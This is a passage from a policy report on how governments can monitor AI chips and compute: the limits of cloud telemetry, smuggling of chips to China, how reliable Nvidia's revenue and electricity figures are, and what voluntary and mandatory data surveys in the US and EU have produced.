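All this assumes that the customer isn't trying to mislead the provider. A deceptive customer could send pointless traffic to imitate users, or split a run into smaller pieces, which would slow the run somewhat. Heim and colleagues list resistance to such evasion among the problems still to solve. Even a correct label doesn't reveal a workload's purpose, because a training run for a bank's chatbot and one for a military planning system can look identical in the telemetry.

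### What encryption, contracts and subletting hide

A cloud provider that can't read a customer's encrypted files still knows how large they are, when they moved, how many chips worked on them and how much electricity the chips used. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit. Confidential computing also protects data while the chip is processing it, so that even the provider's engineers can't read it. Heim and colleagues think confidential computing could eventually help oversight, because a customer might use it to prove one fact about a job, such as which type of data it used, without revealing anything else. That needs more research before a regulator could rely on it.

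Contracts restrict what providers look at, but a provider may still have the technical means to examine a customer's files. People sometimes describe this contractual limit as a technical one. Some laws already override such contracts. Heim and colleagues cite rules that require providers to detect and report images of child sexual abuse. A government could in principle require other checks, but reading an AI developer's code to judge what it is building would be far more intrusive than the narrow task of scanning for known illegal images.

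How much a provider knows also depends on the type of rental. If the customer rents a whole machine and installs its own operating system, the provider may lose the measurements its software would have collected from inside the machine. It can still measure power and network traffic from outside.

When a customer sublets chips, the cloud provider may not know who is using them. A provider that rents 1,000 chips to a reseller has only one account for them, however many clients share the chips. It can still add up the total amount of computing, because the machines are in its own building. When servers are smuggled, Nvidia may know exactly who bought them but not where they are now.

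### Not telling, not asking and having no way to know

When a company says it doesn't know something, a government has to work out whether somebody in the company knows but isn't telling, the company could find out but doesn't ask, or it has no practical way of knowing.

When a company already has the information in its files, the remedy is to require the company to report it. This duty could cover shipment holds like Supermicro's. Banks report suspicious transactions before anyone has proved a crime, and a server maker could likewise tell BIS within days that its compliance staff had stopped an order. BIS would then have learned of the doubts about Company-1 before later shipments left the warehouse, regardless of what a director decided about the hold. To estimate how often companies don't tell BIS about such orders, auditors could randomly sample the orders that companies held or refused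 last year and count how many BIS had heard about.

Where companies lack information because they fail to ask for it, they should have a duty to investigate customers. A duty to report only what is on file would reward them for collecting little information. American export rules partly address this by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as a form of knowledge. To measure how often companies fail to ask, an experienced investigator could spend two days on each of 200 customer files and count the hidden owners and empty offices found. Reporters found an empty office at New Matrix by going to the address.

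Companies have an interest in saying they can't know something when they haven't asked, because inability sounds blameless. Nvidia's position on tracking shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Huang's account of a vast, leaky supply chain suggests inability, but the private assurance that Representative Bill Foster describes suggests the opposite. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A regulator would do better to ask how much it would cost to get the information. It may cost very little for a new chip with Nvidia's software installed, but no reasonable sum may be enough for an H100 that has changed hands twice without any paperwork.

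When a company has no record of something, requiring it to report produces only guesses, or a sworn statement that it is unaware of any problem. The government then has to ask whoever holds the record, such as a shipper, landlord or bank, or investigate for itself. A customer and its employees may be the only sources for the contents of the customer's encrypted files.

Court cases can't show how often companies are in this position, because investigators tend to find schemes whose participants left text messages behind. Random inspections could show this, at least for the location of chips. If inspectors drew 300 servers at random from sellers' lists, visited them at short notice and found every one, BIS could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the servers on those lists were missing. If they failed to find 15, the best estimate would be that 5% were missing, and BIS could check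 how many of the 15 the sellers had already known about. The inspectors should have each server switched on and, where the model allows it, have its chips sign a fresh random number, which a non-working replica couldn't do even if it carried a serial number.

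## How reliable industry's figures are

Random inspections of servers are rare, so officials and researchers mostly rely on numbers that companies prepared for investors, customers or electricity suppliers. Many of these numbers are accurate. Errors tend to come from using them for purposes they weren't made for, such as treating invoices as a record of where chips are.

### Nvidia's sales by country

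Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report for the year that ended on January 26, 2025, attributes $23.7 billion, or 18% of revenue, to customers billed in Singapore. Goods shipped there made up less than 2% of revenue. Nvidia prepared this breakdown for investors interested in its exposure to each country, and at the time based it on customers' billing addresses. The company explained, in a passage Caro quotes, that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere."

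Two percent of about $130 billion is $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of goods billed in Singapore went to other countries. The breakdown didn't list them. Part of that sum could be innocent purchases by an American cloud company whose Asian office pays the bills, and part could be purchases by a broker supplying China. The billing figure doesn't show which explanation is right. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes charts of public data, repeated Nvidia's explanation and then discussed Singapore's role as a conduit.

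By its next annual report, Nvidia had switched to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and had recalculated the earlier year to match. For the same fiscal 2025 sales, revenue from China was $17.1 billion on the old basis, according to Voronoi, and $25.0 billion on the new one, including Hong Kong. The extra $7.9 billion probably came mostly from Chinese companies that paid through offices abroad. Much of it was lawful, because Nvidia could then sell China weaker chips designed to stay within the export limits.

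The new basis is better for export control in one respect, because American rules now depend heavily on where a buyer or its parent company has its headquarters, which billing addresses did not show. But headquarters are an even worse guide than billing addresses to where chips are, as the four invented sales in the table illustrate. The table assumes that Nvidia uses the parent company's headquarters.

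| Sale | By billing address | By headquarters | Where the chips run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Taiwanese manufacturer buys chips for servers bound for Texas | Taiwan | Taiwan | United States |
| An American cloud company's Singapore office pays for servers in Malaysia | Singapore | United States | Malaysia |
| A Chinese company's Singapore office pays for servers in Malaysia | Singapore | China | Malaysia |
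| A Singapore company buys servers and smuggles them to Shenzhen | Singapore | Singapore | China |

Export officials care most about the sale in the last row, but it looks ordinary on either basis. A breakdown by delivery address would not reveal it either if the servers went to Singapore first, but it would give inspectors a starting point. Nvidia must have had such delivery data in 2025, because it calculated that less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped to Singapore. A government could ask for the same calculation for every country.

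Nvidia's quarterly forecasts for investors include a line that officials could easily misread. In both May and August 2026, the company said it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China". The statement covers expected sales to Chinese customers, but not smuggled chips, which Nvidia records as sales to other buyers, or chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### From revenue to a number of chips

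Nvidia doesn't publish a regular count of the AI chips it sells, so outsiders often estimate the number from its revenue. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. The estimate depends on the assumed price per chip and on how much of that revenue came from networking equipment.

There is some evidence on networking. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives networking revenue of $8.19 billion out of $51.21 billion in data center revenue for the same quarter a year earlier, or 16%. For the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported $14.8 billion out of $75.2 billion, or about 20%. Chip prices are much harder to establish because large buyers negotiate them privately. The example below assumes $30,000 and $60,000 per chip, both well under the deliberately high $100,000 used earlier.

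| | Lower price | Higher price |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed networking share | 16% | 20% |
| Revenue left for computing | $90.4 billion | $86.1 billion |
| Assumed revenue per chip | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Number of chips | 3.0 million | 1.4 million |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the price. If the price stays at $30,000, raising the networking share from 16% to 20% lowers the count by only about 5%. An official who could ask Nvidia for only one more number should therefore ask for the average price or, better, the count itself.

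A larger number of chips doesn't necessarily mean more computing power, because the newest chips are both more expensive and more powerful. If the 3.0 million chips were all B200s, with a TPP of 36,000 each, they would equal about 6.9 million H100s. If the 1.4 million chips were all Rubins, with a TPP of 140,000 each, they would equal about 12.7 million H100s. Neither case is realistic, since Nvidia sold a mix of chips and had only begun to ship Rubin. But a planner who assumed the higher chip count meant more computing power could rank the two estimates in the wrong order.

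Even the word "chip" is ambiguous. A Rubin processor has two large pieces of silicon in one package. In 2025 Nvidia called its planned rack the Vera Rubin NVL144, counting each piece, but it now sells the rack as the NVL72, counting each package. Anyone who compares an old announcement with a new one without checking which count each uses could be wrong by a factor of two.

Another problem with announcements is that they describe plans. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026*, an analyst's note, refers to announced projects of about 5 million GPUs. That figure helps investors judge future demand, but it doesn't show how many of the chips have a building, a power connection or a delivery date. Two companies can also announce the same project if one will own the data centre and the other will rent it.

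Comparisons over time can also mislead when quarters differ in length. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130.0 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter. But the forecast includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's filing. Scaled to the usual 13 weeks, the forecast is about $120.7 billion, an increase of 4%.

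Nvidia also changed its categories in 2026. Its May results still split data-centre revenue into computing and networking, but the press release for the following quarter did not. Nvidia now divides this revenue by type of customer. In the October quarter, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers and large consumer internet companies, and $47.5 billion came from everyone else. Revenue from the second group had grown by 195% in a year. That group combines neoclouds, which worry export officials most, with factories, national computing projects and ordinary businesses.

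These choices also affect researchers' data. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment* states that the figures are self-reported. The site had to merge four older categories to keep the series consistent after the change. A ministry that finds the same revenue figure in a research database, an analyst's note and a news article still has only one source, the company that reported it.

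### What Nvidia and outsiders have said about diversion

In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of diversion and added that a Grace Blackwell system, at nearly two tonnes, was too heavy for anyone to slip into a backpack. A system that heavy can still be shipped as freight, and the schemes that American prosecutors have described since then moved servers as commercial cargo with false documents.

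A month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. When Senator Mike Rounds asked about that decision at the December 2026 hearing, Huang said inspections of Megaspeed's data centres had given Nvidia the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes", Mollman reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading investors and the public. He replied that "it was not a lie" because he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

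Huang was more careful in his written testimony than he had been in May 2025. He said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That would be true whether a thousand chips or a million had reached China, as long as Nvidia had trusted the buyers. By then he also accepted that smuggling was happening, but he didn't say how much.

Outsiders have tried to estimate how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published their paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, in June 2025. Epoch AI's range of 290,000 to 1.6 million covers a longer period and is in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, so subtracting one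 estimate from the other would not give the figure for 2025.

Both ranges are too wide to show whether enforcement is improving. But the low end of each is well above zero, and Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024 covers a year that had ended before Huang spoke. The studies also draw partly on the same kinds of material, such as news reports and court cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

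Nvidia's accounts could be correct to the dollar and still show no trace of the problem. By a rough calculation, 140,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $4.2 billion, about 3% of the company's revenue for fiscal 2025. An accountant would treat those chips as normal sales, because somebody ordered them, took delivery and paid.

Internal documents would test the May 2025 statement better than more testimony would. Reports from Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed would show what its staff had noticed by then and whom they had told. Tim Scott said the committee would demand that Nvidia preserve its records. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of board members.

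### Electricity estimates and duplicate requests

National figures for data centres' energy use come mostly from models, because most countries don't combine utilities' meter readings from individual sites. American utilities generally group data centres with other commercial or industrial customers. The European Union requires large sites to report their energy use, but its database has gaps.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produced the best-known estimate of the country's data-centre electricity use in its *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. Its researchers estimated the number of installed servers from equipment shipments, multiplied it by the power that each type draws, and added cooling and other overheads. They arrived at 176 terawatt-hours for 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected 325 to 580 terawatt-hours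 for 2028. The range partly reflects uncertainty about how many AI chips manufacturers would ship.

Shipment data show when equipment left the factory, so modelers also have to assume how long owners keep it running. With a million identical servers shipped every year, 4 million are in use if owners scrap them after four years, and 6 million if owners keep them for six. Assuming six years instead of four raises the estimate of electricity use by half, with no change in the shipment data. The uncertainty about price described above can also affect models that cover AI chips, if analysts derived the shipment figures from revenue.

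Local forecasts can also count the same project several times. A utility plans power stations and lines partly from developers' requests, and a developer who doesn't yet know where it can get power soonest has good reason to apply to several utilities. If it wants one 300-megawatt data centre and applies to five utilities, their forecasts together rise by 1,500 megawatts. None of the applications is false, since the developer would build at any of the sites, but only someone who sees all five can tell that four of the data centres won't be built.

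Applying for a grid connection has often cost little compared with what a place in the queue is worth. Utilities also have limited reason to object, because American regulators usually let them earn a return on the equipment they build, and a high forecast helps justify building it.

In July 2025 Ohio's regulators approved new terms for the utility AEP Ohio that require large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. Requests for power then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13. Duplicates and speculative projects probably explain much of the drop, but some serious developers may have left for a state with easier terms, so the earlier total was not necessarily inflated by the full 17 gigawatts.

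The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, compared past requests for power with actual consumption and found that even data centres that were built had a peak use of only about half the amount requested, on average. When ERCOT applied that ratio and an allowance for delays to its 2025 forecast, the expected peak for 2031 fell from about 218 gigawatts to about 145. A state law passed in June 2025 also makes large customers disclose whether they have filed a similar request elsewhere in Texas, but not whether they have filed one in another state.

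Demand can be strong despite these corrections. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, lowered its near-term forecast in January 2026, partly because it had vetted data-centre requests more strictly. It still expected rapid growth over the following decade.

Chip sales offer a cheap check on power requests that planners could use more. If each chip needs 2.1 kilowatts, as assumed earlier for a B200, the two counts for the October quarter convert as follows:

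1.4 million × 2.1 kW ≈ 3 gigawatts

3.0 million × 2.1 kW ≈ 6 gigawatts

A year of chip sales at that rate would need very roughly 12 to 25 gigawatts worldwide. AEP Ohio alone once had requests for more than 30 gigawatts. Those requests covered several years, newer chips draw more power, and other companies also make AI chips, so the comparison can't show which projects will fail, but it suggests that they could not all have been filled with chips on schedule.

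### The Oxford map of cloud GPUs

Cloud companies publish one kind of location data, the chip types available in each region, because customers have to choose a region when they rent chips. A region is a cluster of linked data centres, usually named after a nearby city or area. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, the academics Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins used the published chip listings to make what they describe as the first attempt at a world map of GPUs in the public cloud.

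The researchers searched the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023. They found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the Nvidia chips they were looking for. Which of the two leading countries ranks first depends on the chip.

| Cloud regions offering | United States | China | Everywhere else |
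|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the listed GPUs | 22 | 27 | 52 |
| V100 (2017) | 17 | 19 | 45 |
| A100 (2020) | 18 | 9 | 21 |
| H100 (launched 2023, by the study's dating) | 8 | 0 | 1 |

China leads on the total but trails badly on the chips that mattered most for training large models at the time. Lehdonvirta and colleagues centre their study on this distinction and divide countries into those whose chips suit training, those whose chips are more useful for running finished models, and those with no GPUs in the public cloud.

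The main weakness of counting regions is that one with 50 H100s counts the same as one with 50,000. To compensate, the researchers interviewed ten experts, including three from hyperscalers. None was willing or able to give concrete numbers, because the companies treat them as highly confidential. They did agree that American regions probably had more chips of any given type, which would widen the American lead. This is plausible, but it is only the interviewees' impression, and some of them came from the companies that have the actual numbers.

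One interviewee thought that hyperscalers had made themselves look "almost omnipotent" and that some regions had very few GPUs. A cloud provider's listing shows that a chip is for sale in a region, but customers may still have to wait a long time for it.

The map covers only what the public can rent from these six companies. Finland appears with one region and no GPUs, yet in 2023 it hosted LUMI, a scientific supercomputer with more than 10,000 AMD GPUs. The map also omits Google's own AI chips and private clusters such as Meta's. One interviewee argued that smuggled chips in China would probably be in private clusters, because a public cloud company that openly offered them would risk its legitimate business with Nvidia. The map's count of zero H100s in China's public cloud is therefore not evidence that China had none.

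A government could fix much of this problem by confidentially asking each cloud company how many chips of each type it has in each region. It could then check a few of the answers against electricity use, which would reveal a region where a company lists many chips but has few installed.

### Reasons to overstate and understate

Companies have reason to overstate their figures to some readers and understate them to others, and a new rule can reverse these incentives.

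Nvidia's revenue exceeded its forecasts by 5% to 7% in each of three quarters. Investors usually respond better to a company that beats its own forecast than to one that falls short, which gives companies a reason to forecast low. Nvidia forecast $65.0 billion for the quarter to January 2026 and earned $68.1 billion. It forecast $91.0 billion for the quarter to July and earned $96.2 billion, then forecast $108.0 billion for the quarter to October and earned $115.8 billion. The October result was far outside the margin of 2% either way that Nvidia had given. An energy planner who relied on these forecasts would have expected slightly too few chips.

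Total revenue is probably the most dependable number in this field, since auditors examine it every year and securities law punishes false statements. Nobody audits a list of cloud regions with GPUs or a developer's request for electricity in the same way, and companies have stronger reasons to distort that information.

| Figure | Reason to make it too high | Reason to make it too low | Check that would expose the error |
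|---|---|---|---|
| Planned data centres and chips | To attract investors and secure suppliers | To avoid local opposition | Building permits, chip orders and satellite images |
| Power requested from a utility | To keep several sites open | To avoid deposits and grid charges | Matching applications across utilities, then meter readings |
| Chips rented to a Chinese customer | To impress lenders with a large contract | To stay under 12,000,000 TPP | Contracts compared with serial numbers and power use |
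| H200s shipped to American customers | To allow more exports to China | Little | Receipts from a random sample of the American buyers |
| Chips known to be diverted | Little | To protect sales and reputation | Surprise inspections and internal compliance files |

The H200 row follows from the January 2026 licence conditions, which tie exports to China to American sales. An exporter that wants to ship more to China can sell more in the United States or falsely report that it has. Before those conditions, nobody had much reason to inflate a count of H200s in the United States. Officials who write a new limit into a rule should therefore expect the figure it depends on to become less reliable, and should arrange a way to verify that figure before the first reports come in.

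Another inexpensive check is to compare what a company tells different parties. A neocloud might tell its bank that a Chinese client has rented 2,000 H100s and tell its supplier that no Chinese client is above the threshold. The bank and the supplier each see only one statement, but an agency with the power to request both could find the contradiction without visiting a data centre.

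## What voluntary and compulsory collection have produced

There is little direct evidence on whether governments get better information about AI chips by requesting it or requiring it. There is almost no public record of what companies reported under Executive Order 14110, and the remote-access rule is only weeks old. But governments have used both voluntary requests and legal requirements to collect information from chipmakers about shortages and from data-centre operators about electricity and water. Those collections are a reasonable guide because they involved some of the same companies and similar concerns about confidentiality.

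### The 2021 request to the chip industry

During the chip shortage of 2021, American car factories stood idle and the Commerce Department couldn't tell where in the supply chain the problem was. Months of meetings with companies hadn't made this clearer, according to Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*. On September 24 the department published a questionnaire, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). Any American or foreign company that designed, made, distributed or bought chips could respond within 45 days.

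Producers had to report which products had the largest backlogs, how many days of stock they held, and each product's top three customers and their shares of sales. Buyers had to say which chips they found hardest to get and how much production they had delayed or cancelled. A company could keep its trade secrets out of the public file if it also submitted a version without them.

The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that it might become compulsory. She told companies that "if they don't comply, then they'll leave me no choice", according to Windows Central's *Chipmakers share data with U.S. government to combat global chip shortage* (2021). On the day of the deadline, she again threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era national-security law. She had also phoned the heads of all the major chip producers, and each had promised to comply.

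The department received more than 150 responses, including one from nearly every major producer. Nobody can calculate a response rate, because the department had invited the whole industry rather than a fixed list of companies.

The largest gap was in the answers about customers. TSMC gave no customer-specific information. Samsung also withheld its customers' names, citing its contracts, and said it had consulted the department first. Raimondo had wanted to know "where are the chips going, is there hoarding or stockpiling happening", and the questionnaire's request for each product's main buyers was the part best suited to finding out.

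The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) came out in January, less than three months after the deadline for responses. Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher than in 2019, and the median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than five. The main bottleneck was factory capacity. The department also identified the types of chip in shortest supply, many of them older designs used in cars and medical devices.

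These findings were useful, but the buyers had picked the chips that gave them the most trouble, so the figures don't describe the whole market. The published results also contain no finding on hoarding. Low stocks among the companies that replied are weak evidence against it, because a hoarder would have had little reason to voluntarily disclose its inventory. Optional enrolment in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence has the same weakness.

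Officials said they would use the answers to work with industry on specific shortages and to look into unusually high prices. They also cited the results in support of $52 billion in chip subsidies, a policy the administration had already chosen. The Senate had voted for those subsidies in June 2021, before the questionnaire existed.

### Europe's data-centre database

The European Union has made reporting compulsory on a much larger scale. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy use, water use and other figures every year. Member states may lower that threshold but not raise it, and sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the industry's European trade association, EUDCA.

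In the first round of reporting, in 2024, operators needed identification numbers from their national governments before they could file, but most governments hadn't yet set up a way to issue them (Dietrich, 2024, *EED reporting limps out of the gate*). The Commission and most member states therefore didn't enforce the original deadline of May 15.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), prepared by outside consultants and researchers, counts reports from 770 data centres, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. The share varied widely by country.

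| Country | Estimated data centres | Data centres that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Six countries, including Czechia and Romania, contributed no usable data. Without Germany, the EU's share falls to 25%. Germany already had its own reporting law, with a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts, which probably explains much of its lead. All these countries had the same European duty, so the differences must come largely from how each government carried it out.

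The 35% isn't a true compliance rate because the estimated total includes an unknown number of sites too small to have to report, and some small sites reported anyway. Of the 770 sites that reported, only 608 stated a capacity above 500 kilowatts. Compliance was 28% if all 2,199 data centres were that large, and 55% if only half were. The consultants couldn't narrow this range because no country could supply a full count of its own data centres.

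Many of the reports also contained errors. The consultants judged 76.8% of the participating data centres reliable after checking whether their figures fell within plausible ranges. Some sites had apparently run at full load for more than 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year. The averages look odd too. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, but that equipment used only about 15.5 million kilowatt-hours in the year:

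15,457,020 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1,760 kW

That would mean the average data centre used about a tenth of its equipment's capacity. The same calculation with medians gives nearly half, which is far more believable. A few operators who entered watts in a box meant for kilowatts could have caused the difference. The consultants were preparing an automatic warning for implausible numbers, which would catch such mistakes with little effort.

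Other gaps are harder to fix. Many European data centre operators rent space to tenants, and they often can't see how the tenants' servers perform or aren't allowed to disclose it under their contracts. The scheme's measure of server capacity, the figure closest to computing power, could not capture the performance of servers with GPUs, so even a complete database would provide little information about AI chips.

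The analysis appeared in July 2025, about 14 months after the original deadline. The Commission plans to use the data for a rating scheme and to start work on minimum performance standards. According to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which helped write the assessment, said that data were too often missing or poor to give a clear picture of energy use.

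### Who may see the European data

The Commission publishes totals and averages but keeps each data centre's figures confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, secured this confidentiality clause while the Commission was drafting the detailed rules. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares the texts and concludes that the Commission copied one recital and one article almost word for word from industry's proposals. The clause applies even to requests under EU laws on access to documents and environmental information.

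*The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a legal commentary from Landmark Chambers, points out that the consultation went much wider than those two organisations. It also quotes a response raising a reasonable worry about sites at secret locations that hold government data. That worry would justify exempting those sites, but the clause covers every data centre.

The directive requires operators to make certain information about their data centres public, a requirement restated in the European Commission's own regulation, but it makes an exception for confidential business information. Whether the clause is lawful depends on how broad that exception is. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament called the clause "unlawful" and asked the Commission to drop it, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026).

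Officials can still read the individual reports, so the clause doesn't reduce what the Commission knows directly. But it prevents outsiders from checking the reports, which would cost the Commission nothing. If the reports were public, a local journalist or an energy researcher could notice that a site claiming two megawatts had a 50-megawatt substation next door.

In its response to the consultation, DigitalEurope also asked for "leniency and flexibility" in reporting some of the performance figures (DIGITALEUROPE, 2024).

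### American surveys of data centres

The EIA, the US energy statistics agency, has been trying to survey data centres for years. It ran a pilot on 50 buildings as part of a wider 2018 survey. The agency concluded in its *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) that it needed a good list of sites and the industry's cooperation before it could publish sound figures.

The EIA then made reporting compulsory for a related industry, cryptocurrency mining, which also fills large buildings with specialised chips. Baker McKenzie's *To End a Lawsuit, Department of Energy Agrees to Halt Its Survey* (2024) reports that the EIA asked the White House budget office for emergency approval on January 24, 2024, received it within days, and ordered miners to report every month. A trade association and a mining company sued on February 22, arguing that there was no emergency, and the next day a judge blocked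 the survey for the plaintiffs. By March 1, 37 days after the EIA's request, the government had abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy all the answers it had received.

The miners won their challenge to the emergency procedure, but the settlement left the EIA free to propose a similar survey after normal public comment, which is a slow process. In March 2026 the agency began voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area, where it had identified 196 companies operating data centres (EIA, 2026). Its administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that the pilots were a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey (EIA, 2026).

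On November 27 the agency proposed that survey, Form EIA-872. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover every data centre designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment, an estimated 1,400 sites. Each would file once a year. The agency puts the total cost at $1,158,268, or about $830 per site, a trivial sum for a building whose equipment may cost tens of millions of dollars. Comments close on January 26, 2027, and the first collection would follow later that year. In the notice, the agency doesn't say whether companies must answer, despite Abbey's letter, and it would publish only combined figures.

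### Texas and the $500 fine

Texas allows a nearly direct comparison because two of its agencies surveyed data centres about water, and companies were legally required to answer only one of the surveys. The Texas Tribune's *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use* (2026) reports that the state's utility commission, which ran the voluntary survey, heard from fewer than a third of the companies it asked. Brad Buckley, a state representative, said the bad data made for a bad study.

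The state's water board has a mandatory survey, and the maximum penalty for ignoring it is $500. A third of the data centres it surveyed responded in 2024 and only 17% in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to the survey's growth from 22 data centres in 2023, when it began, to 341 now. Still, the legal duty was evidently not enough by itself to get most operators to respond. An operator that regards its water use as commercially sensitive might be willing to pay $500 to keep it private.

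### Asking the utility instead

The EIA got far better results when it asked energy suppliers about their customers. For its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, it contacted 610 suppliers that were legally required to answer, and 93% did, according to the EIA's *How We Collected Data Using the 2018 CBECS Energy Supplier Survey* (2023). Among electric utilities, 96% answered. The agency obtained data for 82% of cases, and the rest were missing mostly because some suppliers couldn't match an address to a customer.

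Utilities are in some ways easier to collect data from than data-centre companies. There are fewer of them, they deal with regulators constantly, and a customer's electricity use isn't the utility's own trade secret. However, the agency didn't finish collecting the figures until October 2020, 20 months after the last billing period they covered.

Only 15% of Ireland's data centres appear in the European database, but the Central Statistics Office calculates data centres' total electricity consumption from the network's meter records. In *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2023*, the office put the total at 21% of all metered electricity in the country.

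American policy is moving the same way. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says Congress passed a bill on December 1 requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities already file. It also says the federal energy regulator has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers that use 50 megawatts or more. These measures should help energy planners a great deal but will do little for export control, because electricity meters don't record who owns the chips.

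### Banks and the cost of too many reports

When reporting is compulsory and the penalties are heavy, companies may report too much. Banks are the best-documented case. American banks and other financial firms must file a suspicious activity report when they think a transaction may involve a crime. They filed about 4.6 million in fiscal 2023, or roughly 12,600 a day, according to the *Year in Review* of FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects the reports.

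Investigators follow up on only a small share of the reports they receive. The Bank Policy Institute (2018), in *Getting to Effectiveness*, surveyed 19 institutions and found that law enforcement contacted them about a median of 4% of their reports. The institute lobbies for large banks, which would like to file fewer reports, and police can use a report without contacting the bank. But Europol (2017), in *From Suspicion to Action*, also found that European authorities investigated about 10% of the reports they received.

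Even so, the reports are useful. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies in 2020, and more than 70% said they had used bank reports in investigations. A report that nobody read when it was filed can help years later if its subject turns up in another case.

In *A Theory of 'Crying Wolf'*, Takáts (2011) explains why banks file so many reports of suspected money laundering. A bank may pay a large fine for missing a money launderer but usually pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. As fines rise, the bank reports weaker and weaker suspicions. In the extreme case it reports every customer, and the police learn no more than if it had reported none. Takáts proposes lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

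A server maker facing the same incentives might report every new customer in Malaysia. Suppose 300 companies each sent BIS 150 such reports a year and an official needed two hours for each:

300 × 150 × 2 hours = 90,000 hours

Reading the reports would occupy 50 people, each working 1,800 hours a year. BIS could avoid much of this work by naming the events that trigger a report, such as a shipment that compliance staff have stopped, instead of asking for reports of anything suspicious. The problem hardly arises with a transfer register, because a computer can match sellers' entries with buyers', and more reports improve the matching.

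### Approved buyers with empty offices

A government can also collect a lot of information from a company and still miss basic facts. BIS approved New Matrix and a second Chinese company to receive H200s after detailed licence applications, yet The New York Times found only empty offices at their addresses. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the companies' executives often had links to firms under American sanctions for helping the Chinese military.

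Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the newspaper she was worried that "neither the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing the due diligence needed". Links between executives don't prove that chips would reach the army. BIS may know things about these companies that it can't publish, but it hasn't said that it knew the offices were empty.

The failure, if it was one, had little to do with whether reporting was voluntary or compulsory. Applicants already had to give more information than most reporting laws would require. Somebody had to check their answers, and only about ten Chinese companies had approval by May 2026, few enough for an official or a contractor to visit every listed address. A formal inspection in China needs Beijing's cooperation, but a visitor can usually ask questions at a reception desk without it.

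### Governments that can't compel the companies

Every mandate discussed so far depended on the government having some power over the companies it questioned. The United States is in the strongest position, because Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are American and its export rules apply to American chips abroad. Even so, TSMC gave up no customer names in response to Raimondo's request, and it is doubtful that an American law could have forced the company to hand over records kept in Taiwan.

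The European Union has few large chip designers or cloud companies, but it has data centres. It can require an American company to report on a data centre in Frankfurt because the building is in the EU. It could extend those reports to cover the number and type of AI chips inside. It has no comparable authority over Nvidia's sales to a distributor in Singapore, so it would learn about chips only after they reached Europe and would learn little about those that went elsewhere.

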